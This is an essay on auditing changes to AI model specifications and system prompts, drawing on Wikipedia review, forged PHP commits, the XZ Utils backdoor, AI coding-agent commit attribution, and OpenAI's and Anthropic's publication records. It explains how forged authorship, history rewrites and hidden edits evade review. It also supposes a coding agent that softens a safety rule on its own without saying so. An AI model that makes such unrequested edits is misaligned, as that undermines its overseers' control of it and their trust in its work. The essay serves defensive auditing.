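*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 language editions of Wikipedia in the year before and the year after each adopted a system for reviewing edits before publication. It counted edits that were visible to readers and later reversed. The monthly number fell by about 1.3 standard deviations overall and by about 1.8 among people without accounts, which is a very large drop. This is largely what the system is designed to do, since reviewers reverse many bad edits before readers see them. The study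 would have counted a falsehood as a good edit if a reviewer approved it and nobody ever reversed it.

Any drop in participation was modest. The researchers found some evidence that people without accounts edited less, and the share of newcomers who came back fell very slightly. They found no clear improvement in the quality of submissions.

Review delays were a bigger problem on some sites. German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 reviewers, and the median wait for edits by people without accounts was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400 reviewers, and the median wait was more than 13 days. In April 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped offering the review system to more wikis because of technical problems and the staff time it needed.

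The review system would probably not have stopped Zhemao. Trusted users' edits skip review, and an account on German Wikipedia gains that status automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments. Reviewers can also miss hoaxes, and patrollers had looked at 2,692 of those in Kumar and colleagues' study and let them through.

### Fewer edits and fewer readers

A model specification should be easier to watch than Wikipedia. It is one document, it may change only a few times a week, and a developer can pay someone to read every diff. But if the developer used flagged revisions with an exemption for trusted editors, the exemption would probably cover the whole staff, so the developer would have to review everyone's edits, including those of the people who run the review.

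It is less obvious how much a developer loses by having few readers. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of noticing a bad edit, then:

chance that at least one notices = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a casual reader has a 2% chance of noticing a bad edit. The chance that at least one reader notices is 98% with 200 such readers, but only 10% with five. If those five instead read the diff carefully and each has a 50% chance, it rises to 97%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is too optimistic for colleagues who share the same assumptions or who each expect another to do the checking. Still, a few people assigned to read changes can make up for the lack of a large audience. The hoaxes with 10,000 views suggest that casual readers weren't much protection anyway.

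A developer would have a harder time finding a substitute for someone like Yifan, who had no stake in the articles and could check their factual claims, such as whether Kashin had a silver mine. But Kessler's softened rule about logging is neither true nor false, so a reader has to check it against what the review group agreed.

A developer has one advantage over Wikipedia. If the group that approves changes to the specification records the exact wording it approves, a program can compare every saved revision with that wording and raise an alarm when they differ. The comparison doesn't require judging whether the new rule is wise. It would catch a skipped review, or an edit from a stolen account if the intruder couldn't also change the approval record, but it wouldn't catch a corrupt approval.

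Outsiders can help catch a bad edit only if they see the edited text or its effects. Bloggers who compare published versions would miss an edit like Kessler's, which lasted only a weekend. Users can notice strange answers without seeing any document, as they did with Grok in 2025, but few will ask a model to switch off its logging.

A developer can measure its detection time with Magnus's method. With the security team's knowledge, someone saves an unapproved change to a page that no training job or prompt reads, and the team times how long passes before anyone objects.

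## Forged and misleading authorship in two software projects: PHP and XZ Utils

An AI developer may well keep its specification in Git instead of on a wiki. Git is the program most programmers use to record versions of their files. OpenAI publishes the text of its Model Spec in a Git repository, and xAI has published Grok's system prompts in another. Both are on GitHub, a website that hosts Git repositories and adds accounts, review and access rules.

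Git makes old text harder to alter secretly than MediaWiki does, but its record of who made a change is less reliable. MediaWiki records the account that was logged in, whereas Git records whatever name the person has entered in their settings.

### What a commit contains

Git users call a saved change a commit. If Kessler's weakened sentence had been in a Git repository, the commit might have looked like this, with shortened hashes:

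```
tree       5be1c07   all the files after the change
parent     a90c44e   the commit before this one
author     D. Kessler <dkessler@example.com>  Fri 18:42
committer  D. Kessler <dkessler@example.com>  Fri 18:42

tidy wording
```

The tree line points to a snapshot of every file, and Git computes a diff by comparing two snapshots. The author is the person credited with writing the change, and the committer is the person credited with adding it to the repository. The two differ when, for example, a maintainer accepts a patch that a stranger emailed.

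Both names and both times come from the committer's computer, so anyone can type in Kessler's name or set the clock back to Thursday. A guide on the wiki for PHP, a programming language used on many websites, describes a hypothetical attacker, Mallory, who commits malicious code in Alice's name. Alice gets the blame and can't use the repository to prove her innocence, because "git simply does not store that proof".

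The server that receives a commit can log which account uploaded ("pushed") it, but people who download the repository don't get a copy of that log.

### Rewriting an old commit

Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents:

hash of commit = H(tree, parent's hash, author, committer, message)

Each commit's hash covers its parent's hash, so commits form a chain like the one in Ojewale and colleagues' log, with the same weakness. An intruder who alters an old commit has to replace every later one, but Git can do this automatically, even for thousands of commits, and the resulting history is internally consistent.

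Everyone who downloaded the repository before the rewrite still has the old hashes, usually with the full history. The next time they fetch updates, Git reports that the server's history no longer continues theirs. Someone who first downloads the repository after the rewrite sees nothing wrong. A rewrite is therefore hard to hide in a popular public repository, and much easier to hide in a private one that three employees use.

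### Signed commits and protected branches

A committer can sign a commit with a private key, a secret number usually stored on their computer. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this exact commit was signed with the private key. The signature also covers the earlier history, since the commit contains its parent's hash. However, a valid signature doesn't prove that the key's owner was the person who used it.

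GitHub lets administrators protect a branch, a named line of commits such as the one a company publishes from. They can set GitHub to refuse commits that are unsigned, rewrite history or lack a second person's approval. With the approval rule on, Kessler's edit would have needed a colleague's approval.

GitHub stores these rules and approvals in its own database, though, not in the commits. A downloaded copy of the repository would include Kessler's commit but not the colleague's approval. If an administrator switched the rule off for ten minutes, the commits made in that time would look the same as any others. An auditor therefore needs the host's records as well as the repository.

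### Two false commits to PHP

On 28 March 2021 someone added a commit to PHP's source code in the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, who created the language. The new code would have let an attacker run commands on any website using that version of PHP.

PHP's developers routinely read commits after they go in. According to DevStyler, Michael Voříšek first pointed out the odd line, and another developer explained what it did. Nikita Popov, a PHP maintainer, said in an interview that the reviewers found the commit "a couple of hours after it was made" and reverted it right away. The timeline in PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net* (2021) suggests that it took longer, with the server receiving the commit at 03:58 UTC and Popov's revert dated 09:16.

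Someone restored the malicious code at 16:13 that day, this time in Popov's name. Another developer, Levi Morrison, removed it about an hour and forty minutes later.

The investigators changed their minds twice about how the intruder had got in. Nikita Popov first assumed that someone had broken into Lerdorf's account, so he revoked its access. In hindsight, the commit was no reason to suspect that account, because anyone with permission to push could have typed Lerdorf's name. After the second commit, Popov checked the server's push log, which had entries for the neighbouring commits but none for the two malicious ones. This suggested that the intruder controlled the server itself, and Popov (2021) told PHP's developers that "everything points towards a compromise of the git.php.net server".

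That was also probably wrong. The server also accepted commits over the web with an ordinary password, which Popov hadn't known, and these bypassed the log he had checked. The web server's log showed that both commits had arrived this way, through Lerdorf's and Popov's accounts. The intruder tried three wrong usernames for Popov before finding the right one, and then got in within minutes. The passwords may have come from a leaked copy of PHP's user database, but the investigators had no direct evidence of a leak, and someone with that database shouldn't have had to guess usernames.

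The names on the commits therefore matched the accounts that pushed them, but the account holders had not made the commits. The project could establish this much only because a web server had logged requests.

PHP moved its main repository to GitHub, required two-factor authentication there, and reset every password. It also replaced the old login system, which had stored passwords in a weak form. One developer asked whether the project should ban direct pushes, so that someone would review each change before it went in. Another remembered that changes to the PHP website's repository used to go live automatically, and asked whether they still did. An AI developer that loads its system prompt from a repository should ask whether changes there go live automatically, because a bad commit could reach users before any reviewer has seen it.

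Lerdorf favoured requiring signatures on commits to PHP's source code. This would probably have stopped the intruder, who had passwords but, as far as anyone knows, no keys. It would have failed if a stolen password was enough to register a new key. Three years later, Rethans (2024), in *Requiring GPG Commit Signing*, asked PHP's developers whether they should require signatures, and one replied that he thought signatures were already required.

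### Jia Tan joins XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools found on many Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby until someone using the name Jia Tan began to help. These are the main dates in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| April to June 2022 | Other correspondents complain of slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project |
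| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds commits directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds test files containing hidden malicious code |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0 with the backdoor |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1 with a revised backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund privately reports the backdoor |
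| 29 March 2024 | Freund makes it public |

The correspondents who pressed Collin used names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens. Many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, and someone probably invented these correspondents to get Jia Tan more control. Jia Tan also did a lot of useful work, and by June 2022 Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. The Intercept (2024) explains that this position allowed Jia Tan to add code without anyone's approval.

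The malicious XZ Utils commits carried the name Jia Tan, which belonged to a real account with more than two years of history. The name was not forged, but nobody had established who was using the account. As of March 2026, *The XZ Backdoor* (Pedersen, 2026) still described the attacker as an unknown hacker or group.

Investigators looked for clues in the time zones that Git stores with each date. Most of Jia Tan's commits were set to UTC+8, which covers China and several other countries, but a few were set to UTC+2, the winter time in Finland, where Collin lives. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, withdrew the UTC+2 commits as a clue after finding two copies of the same change. Both listed Collin as the author, at 23:21:26 on 5 March 2024. One listed Collin as the committer two minutes later, and the other listed Jia Tan as the committer at exactly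 the author time. Jia Tan had apparently copied Collin's commit to another branch with an option that reuses the author's date, including its time zone.

The two copies have different hashes, although neither contains anything suspicious. An auditor who finds the same change under two hashes should therefore check for a copied commit before suspecting tampering. The remaining UTC+8 dates are also weak evidence, since Jia Tan could have set the computer's time zone.

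### A package that differed from the repository

Many Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble complete Linux systems, built XZ from a release package rather than directly from the repository. A release package is a compressed file of source code that a maintainer prepares. It normally includes some extra files that a program generates during preparation.

Jia Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the package. The repository contained test files with hidden code, which did nothing until activated by a file found only in the package. Freund (2024) noted in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that GitHub's automatic "source code" downloads, which he thought came straight from the repository, didn't contain the activating line.

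Someone who read every commit would therefore have missed part of the attack. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra file, but also many legitimate extra files. To see that something was wrong with this one, the reader would also have had to compare it with the standard version.

The packages did have valid signatures. Collin, who uses the name Larhzu on GitHub, confirms on his page about the backdoor that Jia Tan created and signed both. The Fedora distribution had stored Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, according to Persson, so a check against that key would have passed. When the news broke, Persson thought it possible either that an attacker had prepared this for a long time or that someone had stolen an honest developer's key and passwords. The signatures would have been valid in both cases. Freund thought theft less likely, because the committer had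 spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for the problems the backdoor caused.

### Half a second

Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that remote logins on test versions of Debian used a lot of processing power, and that a program for finding memory errors was reporting faults. In one of his measurements, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. He first suspected Debian's own packaging, then traced the problem to XZ.

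The test files had been public for 34 days when he reported the backdoor. By then the compromised versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. The attack was caught because of how the software behaved when it ran, and a less clumsy backdoor might have lasted much longer. A developer that monitors only its specification's revision history would be relying on a method that failed to catch this attack.

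Removing the backdoored version took more than reverting a commit. Debian issued a package called "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1", which contained the older version 5.4.5 but had a number high enough for computers to install it as an update. Debian also stopped building software while it rebuilt its build machines, apparently in case the backdoor had infected them.

Collin still had to work out which of Jia Tan's other contributions he could trust. He published commit-by-commit review notes on the website of Tukaani, his umbrella project, with the first complete version appearing on 29 May 2024, two months after the disclosure. He judged most of the commits sound. None were signed, but he found no evidence that anyone had forged a committer's name.

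Some names were nevertheless misleading for innocent reasons. Jia Tan put one commit in Collin's name by agreement, because Collin had done much of the work. Collin edited two large changes and committed them in Jia Tan's name. He also wrote almost all of one file that appears in a Jia Tan commit. Removing everything credited to Jia Tan would therefore have thrown out some of Collin's code and kept some of Jia Tan's.

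One of the harmful changes was a single full stop at the start of a line, which stopped XZ from detecting Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* lists Collin as the committer and suggests that he probably missed it. The diff would have shown the full stop, so the record was accurate, but a knowledgeable reader still appears to have overlooked it.

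Collin and others considered deleting the malicious test files from the repository's history, partly because antivirus programs flagged them. This would have meant dropping eight commits and changing the hash of every later commit. They left the history alone, which also preserved the evidence.

On 5 April 2024, GitHub closed all of XZ's open proposals for changes, but its own records wrongly attributed the closures to Collin. Collin says he closed none that day. When he tried to reopen them a week later, GitHub closed them and again attributed the closures to him.

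### What would expose each kind of deception

If someone puts a colleague's name on a commit, either required signatures or a server log of who pushed it will usually expose the forgery. PHP's investigators were right to look for such a log, but they had to find every way a commit could reach the repository.

Signatures wouldn't have exposed Jia Tan, who had a signing key and used it. Requiring a second reviewer might have helped, as might checking people's identities before letting them publish releases. An AI developer normally knows who its employees are, so an invented person is less of a risk to it than to a volunteer project. But an employee could still be secretly working for someone else, and the correct name in the repository wouldn't reveal that.

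To find out whether a company shipped what it recorded, someone has to compare the two, because signed commits and better identity checks won't reveal a difference. Arch Linux, another distribution, switched to building XZ from the repository on the day of Freund's private report. For a system prompt, the equivalent is to compare the text in the repository with the text the servers load, and for a specification used in training, with the copy each training job read.

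### Edits that AI agents make

In an AI coding agent, a model edits files and runs commands, including the command that makes a commit. An agent on Kessler's laptop would normally use Kessler's Git settings, so Git would record D. Kessler as both author and committer. If the laptop signs commits automatically, the agent's commit would also carry Kessler's valid signature.

Git has no field for the agent, the instructions it received, or whether a person read the result. If Kessler asked an agent to shorten a page of the specification and the agent changed "must not" to "should avoid" on its own, the commit would look the same as if Kessler had chosen those words.

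Developers fill this gap mainly with labels in the commit message. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a line that credits Claude as co-author and is on by default. VelvetShark's *How to stop Claude Code from adding itself as co-author and contributor*, updated in November 2026, explains that the line names the particular model and that one setting removes it from future commits. OpenAI's agent Codex has a similar option, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, shows how to turn the label on for automated jobs and off for exploratory work.

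A missing label therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. In spring 2026 programmers found that a label could also be false. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, had started adding a line by default that named the AI assistant Copilot as a co-author. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the line appeared even when Copilot hadn't helped. A bug had credited Copilot with other text completions, even for people who had turned off the editor's AI features. Microsoft returned the default to off within weeks and said it would ask for consent before adding the line.

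The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, emphasize that a person must be responsible for submitted code. Contributors add a typed "Signed-off-by" line, not a cryptographic signature, to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding that line. A human must review the code, sign off and take full responsibility, and should add an "Assisted-by" line to disclose the AI's help. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer who promised to write the policy made no commitment to enforce it.

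The version of the rule in Linux 7.0 called for the agent's name and the model's version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the details gave companies free advertising and reviewers little information. In an accompanying message, Brauner wrote, without giving figures, that most people outside the core contributors don't disclose their AI use anyway.

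The shorter label may be enough for someone deciding how carefully to read a patch, but it would be a poor choice for a model specification. A developer who learned that one model version tended to soften safety rules would want to find every edit that version had helped with.

GitHub keeps fuller records for its Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's machines instead of the user's. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author. Since March 2026, the commit message has also linked to a log of the agent's session (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). A reviewer can read the log to find out why the agent made a change. In Kessler's case, the log could show whether the request was to shorten the page or to weaken the rule.

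At first Copilot's name was easy to fake. In June 2025 the blogger safnet (2025) copied the agent's details into a commit of his own, which appeared to come from Copilot. The only sign of the forgery was the missing "Verified" badge. He also had to switch off his repository's signature requirement to accept Copilot's real commits, because the agent didn't sign them. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent has signed its commits since April 2026 and can now work in repositories that require signatures. The badge is evidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the person who set the task had permission to change the document.

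Naming the agent as author could undermine separation of duties. If the approval rule treated only the agent as the author, Kessler could ask it to weaken the sentence and then approve the result. GitHub prevents this for Copilot by not letting the person who asked for a change supply its required approval. A developer that uses a different agent or host should make sure the same restriction applies.

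The session log may not survive if the agent ran on Kessler's laptop. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that users can delete local sessions but can only archive cloud ones. Local sessions are also private unless the user shares them. A developer that lets agents edit its specification could require them to run in the cloud, or copy every local log to a server that the agent's user doesn't control.

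## What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about changes to their specifications

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec as a series of dated releases. Anyone can compare two releases word by word, but people outside the company can't see the edits made between them. An editing history such as Wikipedia's would show those edits, including drafts and mistakes, and the account that made each one.

### Where OpenAI records changes

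OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. When it released the second version on 12 February 2025, it opened a GitHub repository for the spec and placed the text in the public domain, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Anyone may therefore keep and republish old versions, and auditors can compare those copies with OpenAI's to detect later tampering. OpenAI also said it would no longer write a blog post for every update.

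OpenAI now publishes changes to its Model Spec in four places. The repository holds the source text and, according to its front page, an archive of every web version from the second release onwards. The Model Spec website gives each release its own dated address. A changelog lists individual changes. The release notes on OpenAI's help pages, which also announce new models, summarise each update in a few paragraphs.

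The repository also contains prompts for testing models. Each file of prompts covers one part of the Spec and has a short tag, which appears as a footnote in the matching passage of the source text. An auditor could use these tags to follow a passage that OpenAI has moved or reworded, as long as the tag stayed with it.

The release notes are the easiest of these records to read, but the least complete. The table takes the first four updates from OpenAI's page. It takes the last from the copy in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that tracks product announcements.

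| Release | Main changes described | Wording for other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | New order of authority levels; principles for AI agents | "several other improvements" |
| 27 October 2025 | Users in distress; emotional reliance on the model; instructions found in tool outputs | "minor copy edits and clarifications" |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | "minor edits and clarifications" |
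| 18 August 2026 | Relationships with teenagers; false premises; capabilities and limits | "a few other small changes" |
| 29 October 2026 | Five values; context and memory; oversight; side effects | "adjusts some behavioral defaults" |

Every note includes a catch-all phrase for changes it doesn't describe. Most of those changes are probably harmless, but "minor" is the publisher's judgment, just as MediaWiki editors decide whether to mark their own edits as minor. Readers can check that judgment by comparing the dated versions.

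A change can be easy to misread even when the publisher describes it. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed its top level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above System. Platform and System instructions had previously had equal authority. Someone who skimmed the diff could notice only the new name and miss the change in ranking.

The date on a note also may not be the day it was published. Releasebot first recorded the October 2026 note on 6 November, eight days after its printed date, although it had recorded another OpenAI note dated 29 October the same day. OpenAI may have added the Model Spec note late, or the tracker may have missed it. The delay did no harm, since the new Spec was already public. But the date on a note, like the date in a Git commit, is only the publisher's claim, and an auditor who needs the actual time of publication should look for an independent copy.

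### Three commits and dozens of writers

A copy of the repository page from October 2025 shows three commits in total. By then, OpenAI had published three or four versions since opening the repository, depending on whether the copy predates the 27 October release. The commits therefore appear to be releases, which is what OpenAI had said it would put there.

The published commits can't be the individual edits to OpenAI's Model Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that dozens of people had directly contributed text to the Spec. A commit normally credits one author, so the person named on a release is probably the one who prepared or uploaded it. A signature on that commit could show whose key signed the published version, but not who wrote a particular sentence.

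An edit that lasts only a weekend, as Kessler's did, does not appear in the releases. If Kessler had worked at OpenAI and nobody had noticed the softer rule, the next release would have included it, in a commit under the name of a colleague who may never have read the rule closely.

Eight months passed between the December 2025 and August 2026 releases of the Spec. OpenAI's release notes for that period list several new models, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those entries includes the version of the Spec that OpenAI used in training. An auditor can't tell from them whether OpenAI trained a model on the December text or on an internal draft, so a short-lived edit that never reached a release might still have affected a model.

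### Proposals, objections and approvals

OpenAI is fairly open about how it writes the Spec. It says any employee can propose a change and a cross-functional group approves the result. Dozens of people write text, and many more, from departments including engineering, legal and communications, comment on it. Most updates start from public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in company policy or new products.

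Little of this activity leaves a public trace:

| Step | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Members of the public give feedback | Comments posted in public, and whatever OpenAI publishes about its consultations |
| An employee proposes a change | Nothing, unless the change reaches a release |
| Colleagues object or suggest other wording | Nothing |
| The group approves the final text | That a release came out, but not who approved it or on what conditions |
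| OpenAI publishes the release | The full text, the changelog and the release note |

The objections missing from the published record would be especially useful to an auditor. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised that its staff could often reach real consensus, particularly when they wrote down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. An auditor would want to read those notes. If colleagues had rejected a less strict logging rule three times before it appeared in a release, the auditor would have good reason to ask who had brought it back. An auditor who had only the release would not know about the rejections and would have no reason to be suspicious.

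Approval of a release is also weaker evidence of review than approval of an edit. A group that signs off a long document after eight months of changes has formally approved every sentence, but its members may have discussed only the ones somebody pointed out. If Kessler slipped the softer rule into the draft beforehand, the group's approval would make an unreviewed edit look properly authorised.

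Some changes to the Spec begin in other documents. OpenAI describes much of the work as translating existing safety and policy decisions into simpler, more consistent language. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI warns that the public text "may not include every detail" and that some instructions to its models can come from more detailed policies or system messages.

Publishing every edit to the Spec wouldn't show auditors who improperly changed an internal policy. Suppose someone improperly weakens a policy, and a writer unaware of this updates the Spec to match. The Spec's history would correctly name the writer, who has done nothing wrong. To find the improper change, an auditor would need the policy's history.

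### The rewrite of 29 October 2026

Outsiders can learn much about OpenAI's latest revision by comparing it with the previous published version. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it added a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, and new defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style and, as Constantin reported, started calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

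Mowshowitz had reviewed an earlier version in depth, so this time he worked from the comparison document he had commissioned. He found many passages moved or reworded, often piecemeal, and thought most of the line edits were improvements. The red-line principles, OpenAI's most basic public commitments, had not changed, and the order of authority was fundamentally the same. He judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

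He did find some changes of meaning. The clearest was the demotion of the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level. OpenAI's records describe this change in different amounts of detail:

| Record | Description of the change |
|---|---|
| Release note | OpenAI "revises guidance" on side effects |
| Changelog | The principle is now at user level |
| Old and new versions compared | The principle moved from root level to user level |

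The release note shows only that something about side effects changed. The changelog gives the principle's new level, and the comparison also shows the old one, so a reader can see that the principle has lost authority. The earlier notes go back to September 2025, when OpenAI announced the principle as part of its guidance for agents. OpenAI wanted models to prefer reversible actions and to tell users about irreversible ones.

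Diffs generally obscure the effect of a change in authority level, because the Spec prints the level only once, beneath a section's heading. An editor who changes that one word changes when users can override every default in the section, but the diff marks none of the sentences as altered. An auditor should therefore extract the headings and levels from both versions and compare them separately before reading the rules.

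The new Spec also contains a root-level instruction that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. So users can override the general principle about side effects but not this rule, beyond the exception it already contains. It would therefore be too simple to say that OpenAI weakened its guidance on side effects.

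Mowshowitz also objected to how OpenAI classified some deletions. The old Spec had sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI cut them back as part of retiring style guidance, but he argued that loving humanity is not a style. In March, OpenAI explained that it placed tone and style at guideline level, where context alone can override an instruction, and truthfulness and objectivity at the higher user level. The two sections had been at user level, above ordinary style advice, which gives his objection some support.

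This shows why an auditor shouldn't use the publisher's categories to decide which deletions to read, since a busy reader would skip a heading like "Retired style guidance". It doesn't show that anyone did anything improper.

### The list of risks

The rewrite of the Spec's list of risks is harder to compare, because OpenAI changed the categories themselves. In the October 2025 version they were misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new categories are manipulation by third parties, failures originating with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The older text gave examples, which show roughly how the risks have moved:

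| Example in the October 2025 text | Old category | Where it seems to belong now |
|---|---|---|
| The model deletes all the user's files when asked to clean up a desktop | Misaligned goals | Failures originating with GPT |
| The model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a website | Misaligned goals | Manipulation by third parties |
| The model gives the wrong dose of a medicine | Execution errors | Failures originating with GPT |
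| The model gives a user advice that helps with a violent act | Harmful instructions | Harmful instructions from users or developers |

OpenAI has split one old category and merged part of it with another. A diff shows the deleted and added headings but not how the old categories relate to the new ones. Mowshowitz welcomed separating third parties from users and developers, but he wanted to keep the distinction between a model that pursues the wrong goal and one that makes a mistake. He suggested four categories.

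He also thought OpenAI had changed its explanation of root-level rules for the worse. The October 2025 text says these rules mostly stop models from contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking laws or undermining the chain of command. He found that the new text puts less emphasis on physical harm and the chain of command, and more on exposing private information and breaking laws, though he acknowledged that most of the key elements appear in both versions. The passage explains what the rules are for, so a change of emphasis might not affect any particular rule, but it might influence how people write new ones.

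An auditor who wants to know when a rule changed and who approved it should compare each release with the one immediately before it. OpenAI published two releases between the October 2025 and October 2026 versions. In the second, in August 2026, it removed outdated advice for models that don't reason before answering. Someone who compared only the two October versions would wrongly count that removal as part of the October 2026 rewrite.

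### How to find a weakened rule in rearranged text

A small invented example shows why a rewrite is a good place to hide an edit. The old version of a specification has two rules in its second chapter:

```
The assistant must tell the user before it deletes a file.
The assistant should keep a list of the files it has changed.
```

In the new version, they are in the fifth chapter:

```
GPT should keep a list of the files it has changed.
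GPT should normally tell the user before it deletes a file.
```

Only one of these two rules has changed in meaning, but an ordinary diff marks both old lines as deleted and, many pages later, both new lines as added. In a real rewrite, hundreds of other marked lines would appear in between.

The auditor can find the change that matters by undoing the harmless ones first. Replacing "The assistant" with "GPT" throughout the old text makes the rule about keeping a list identical in both versions, so a program can match the two copies and report that the sentence has moved. Git has an option that highlights moved lines like this. The rule about deleting files still has no exact match, so the auditor looks for the most similar sentence in the new text and compares the two word by word, which shows that "must" has become "should normally".

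A program can do most of this work, but it has trouble when a writer splits a sentence in two or replaces several specific rules with one general principle. A person then has to decide which passages correspond, and others may reasonably disagree.

A developer could make a rewrite much easier to review by splitting it into separate commits, with one to rename the model, another to move passages, and a third to change meaning. Anyone could check the first by making the same replacement in the old text and confirming that the result matches, and the second by confirming that it contains the same sentences in a different order. Reviewers would then need to read only the third closely. The developer would not have to publish its drafts or the names of its staff.

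### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023. It was a list of short principles drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Claude used the principles during training to judge and improve its own answers.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, though it keeps some firm rules. The company said it had come to believe that a model needs to understand the thinking behind a rule to apply it well in new situations. Anthropic put this version in the public domain too.

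Readers can compare the two constitutions by subject, such as honesty, but a diff is practically useless because the documents share almost no sentences. For the same reason, readers can't tell from the two documents when Anthropic adopted a particular idea during the 32 months between them.

In late November 2025, a researcher, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of a long text about Claude's character and values. A few days later, Amanda Askell, who led the writing of the new constitution, confirmed that the text was based on a real document, that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, and that the company was still revising it. At that point, Anthropic had released a model trained on the document but had published only the 2023 list.

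Anthropic had good reason to finish the text before releasing it, and it released the constitution within two months. But the case confirms that a release date is poor evidence of when a text began to affect a model. An auditor who assumed that the new constitution first affected models in January 2026 would have examined the wrong ones.

Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI about who wrote its document. It names Askell as the lead author and credits several others, including Carlsmith, with major contributions. It also asked Claude models for feedback. Anthropic expects to revise the constitution because parts of it will probably look mistaken in hindsight, but the constitution does not specify who must approve revisions. OpenAI describes a group that approves changes but does not name its members or the writers of its specification.

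The constitution also overrides Anthropic's more specific guidelines for Claude when they conflict with it, so an auditor can treat a guideline that contradicts the constitution as an error or worse. But a guideline could still change Claude's behaviour on a subject the constitution leaves open, and the constitution's revision history would not record that change.

### The archive of Claude's system prompts

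Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. It groups them by model, dates each one, and keeps older prompts on the page when it adds a new one. Anyone can therefore compare two successive prompts to see which sentences changed.

This archive fills part of the gap left by the constitution, because an edit to a prompt takes effect as soon as Anthropic deploys it. If Claude's answers about a subject changed last week, the archive is a sensible place to look first. It doesn't include the prompts written by companies that build on Claude, and Anthropic has often left out the instructions for using tools such as web search. The entries also don't list an author, an approver or a reason for each change.

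In its January 2026 release notes, OpenAI announced an update to the system prompt that sets the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant. It said the model would be more conversational and better at adapting its tone, but it didn't include the prompt's wording. Users therefore couldn't check from the note whether the new prompt contained anything else.

### Other developers

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish model specifications, but that there is still little independent guidance on how to write one. Microsoft's rulebook is a recent example of a published specification. xAI's public repository contains system prompts rather than a specification.

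### Should developers publish every edit?

There are fair reasons for publishing only releases, the best being that people draft more honestly in private. To write a rule about suicide or biological weapons, staff have to discuss where current models fail, try wording that turns out to have a loophole, and argue for positions they later drop. A public draft could show attackers which requests a model handles badly. Staff who expected their objections to be quoted in a newspaper might also raise them by telephone instead of in writing, which would leave the auditor with a worse record than before.

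Naming editors also raises a privacy problem, because an employee could be harassed over a sentence about politics, sex or the treatment of children that a large group had approved. Wikipedia's editors can use pseudonyms, and a developer could do something similar by publishing a stable label for each editor, such as "policy writer 4", and keeping the real names private. In a small team, though, colleagues and former colleagues could often guess who was behind a label.

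Readability is a weaker reason, because a developer can publish both a diff between two releases and the much longer edit history. Few people would read eight months of small edits by dozens of writers, but the history can go on a separate page, as it does on Wikipedia, which shows the current article by default.

However, a release history omits the evidence that matters most in the cases of tampering described so far. It leaves out edits reversed before publication, and it combines an intruder's change with everyone else's under one name. It also can't show an outsider that somebody altered a sentence after a group approved the document, because the approved draft and the published text look like the same document.

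OpenAI likens the Spec to a written constitution together with the case law that interprets it, and argues that published rules constrain change "by requiring any change to be explicit". The dated versions largely meet that standard for the wording, since anyone can compare two releases, but not for the decisions behind the changes. A court ruling normally includes the judges' names, their reasons and often a dissent, whereas OpenAI publishes only some of its reasons.

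The public would gain a lot if each release included any change in each section's authority level, a reason for each change of meaning, the departments that approved the text, and separate commits for renaming and moving. It probably doesn't need every draft, and these additions would reveal little about any employee or unfinished rule.

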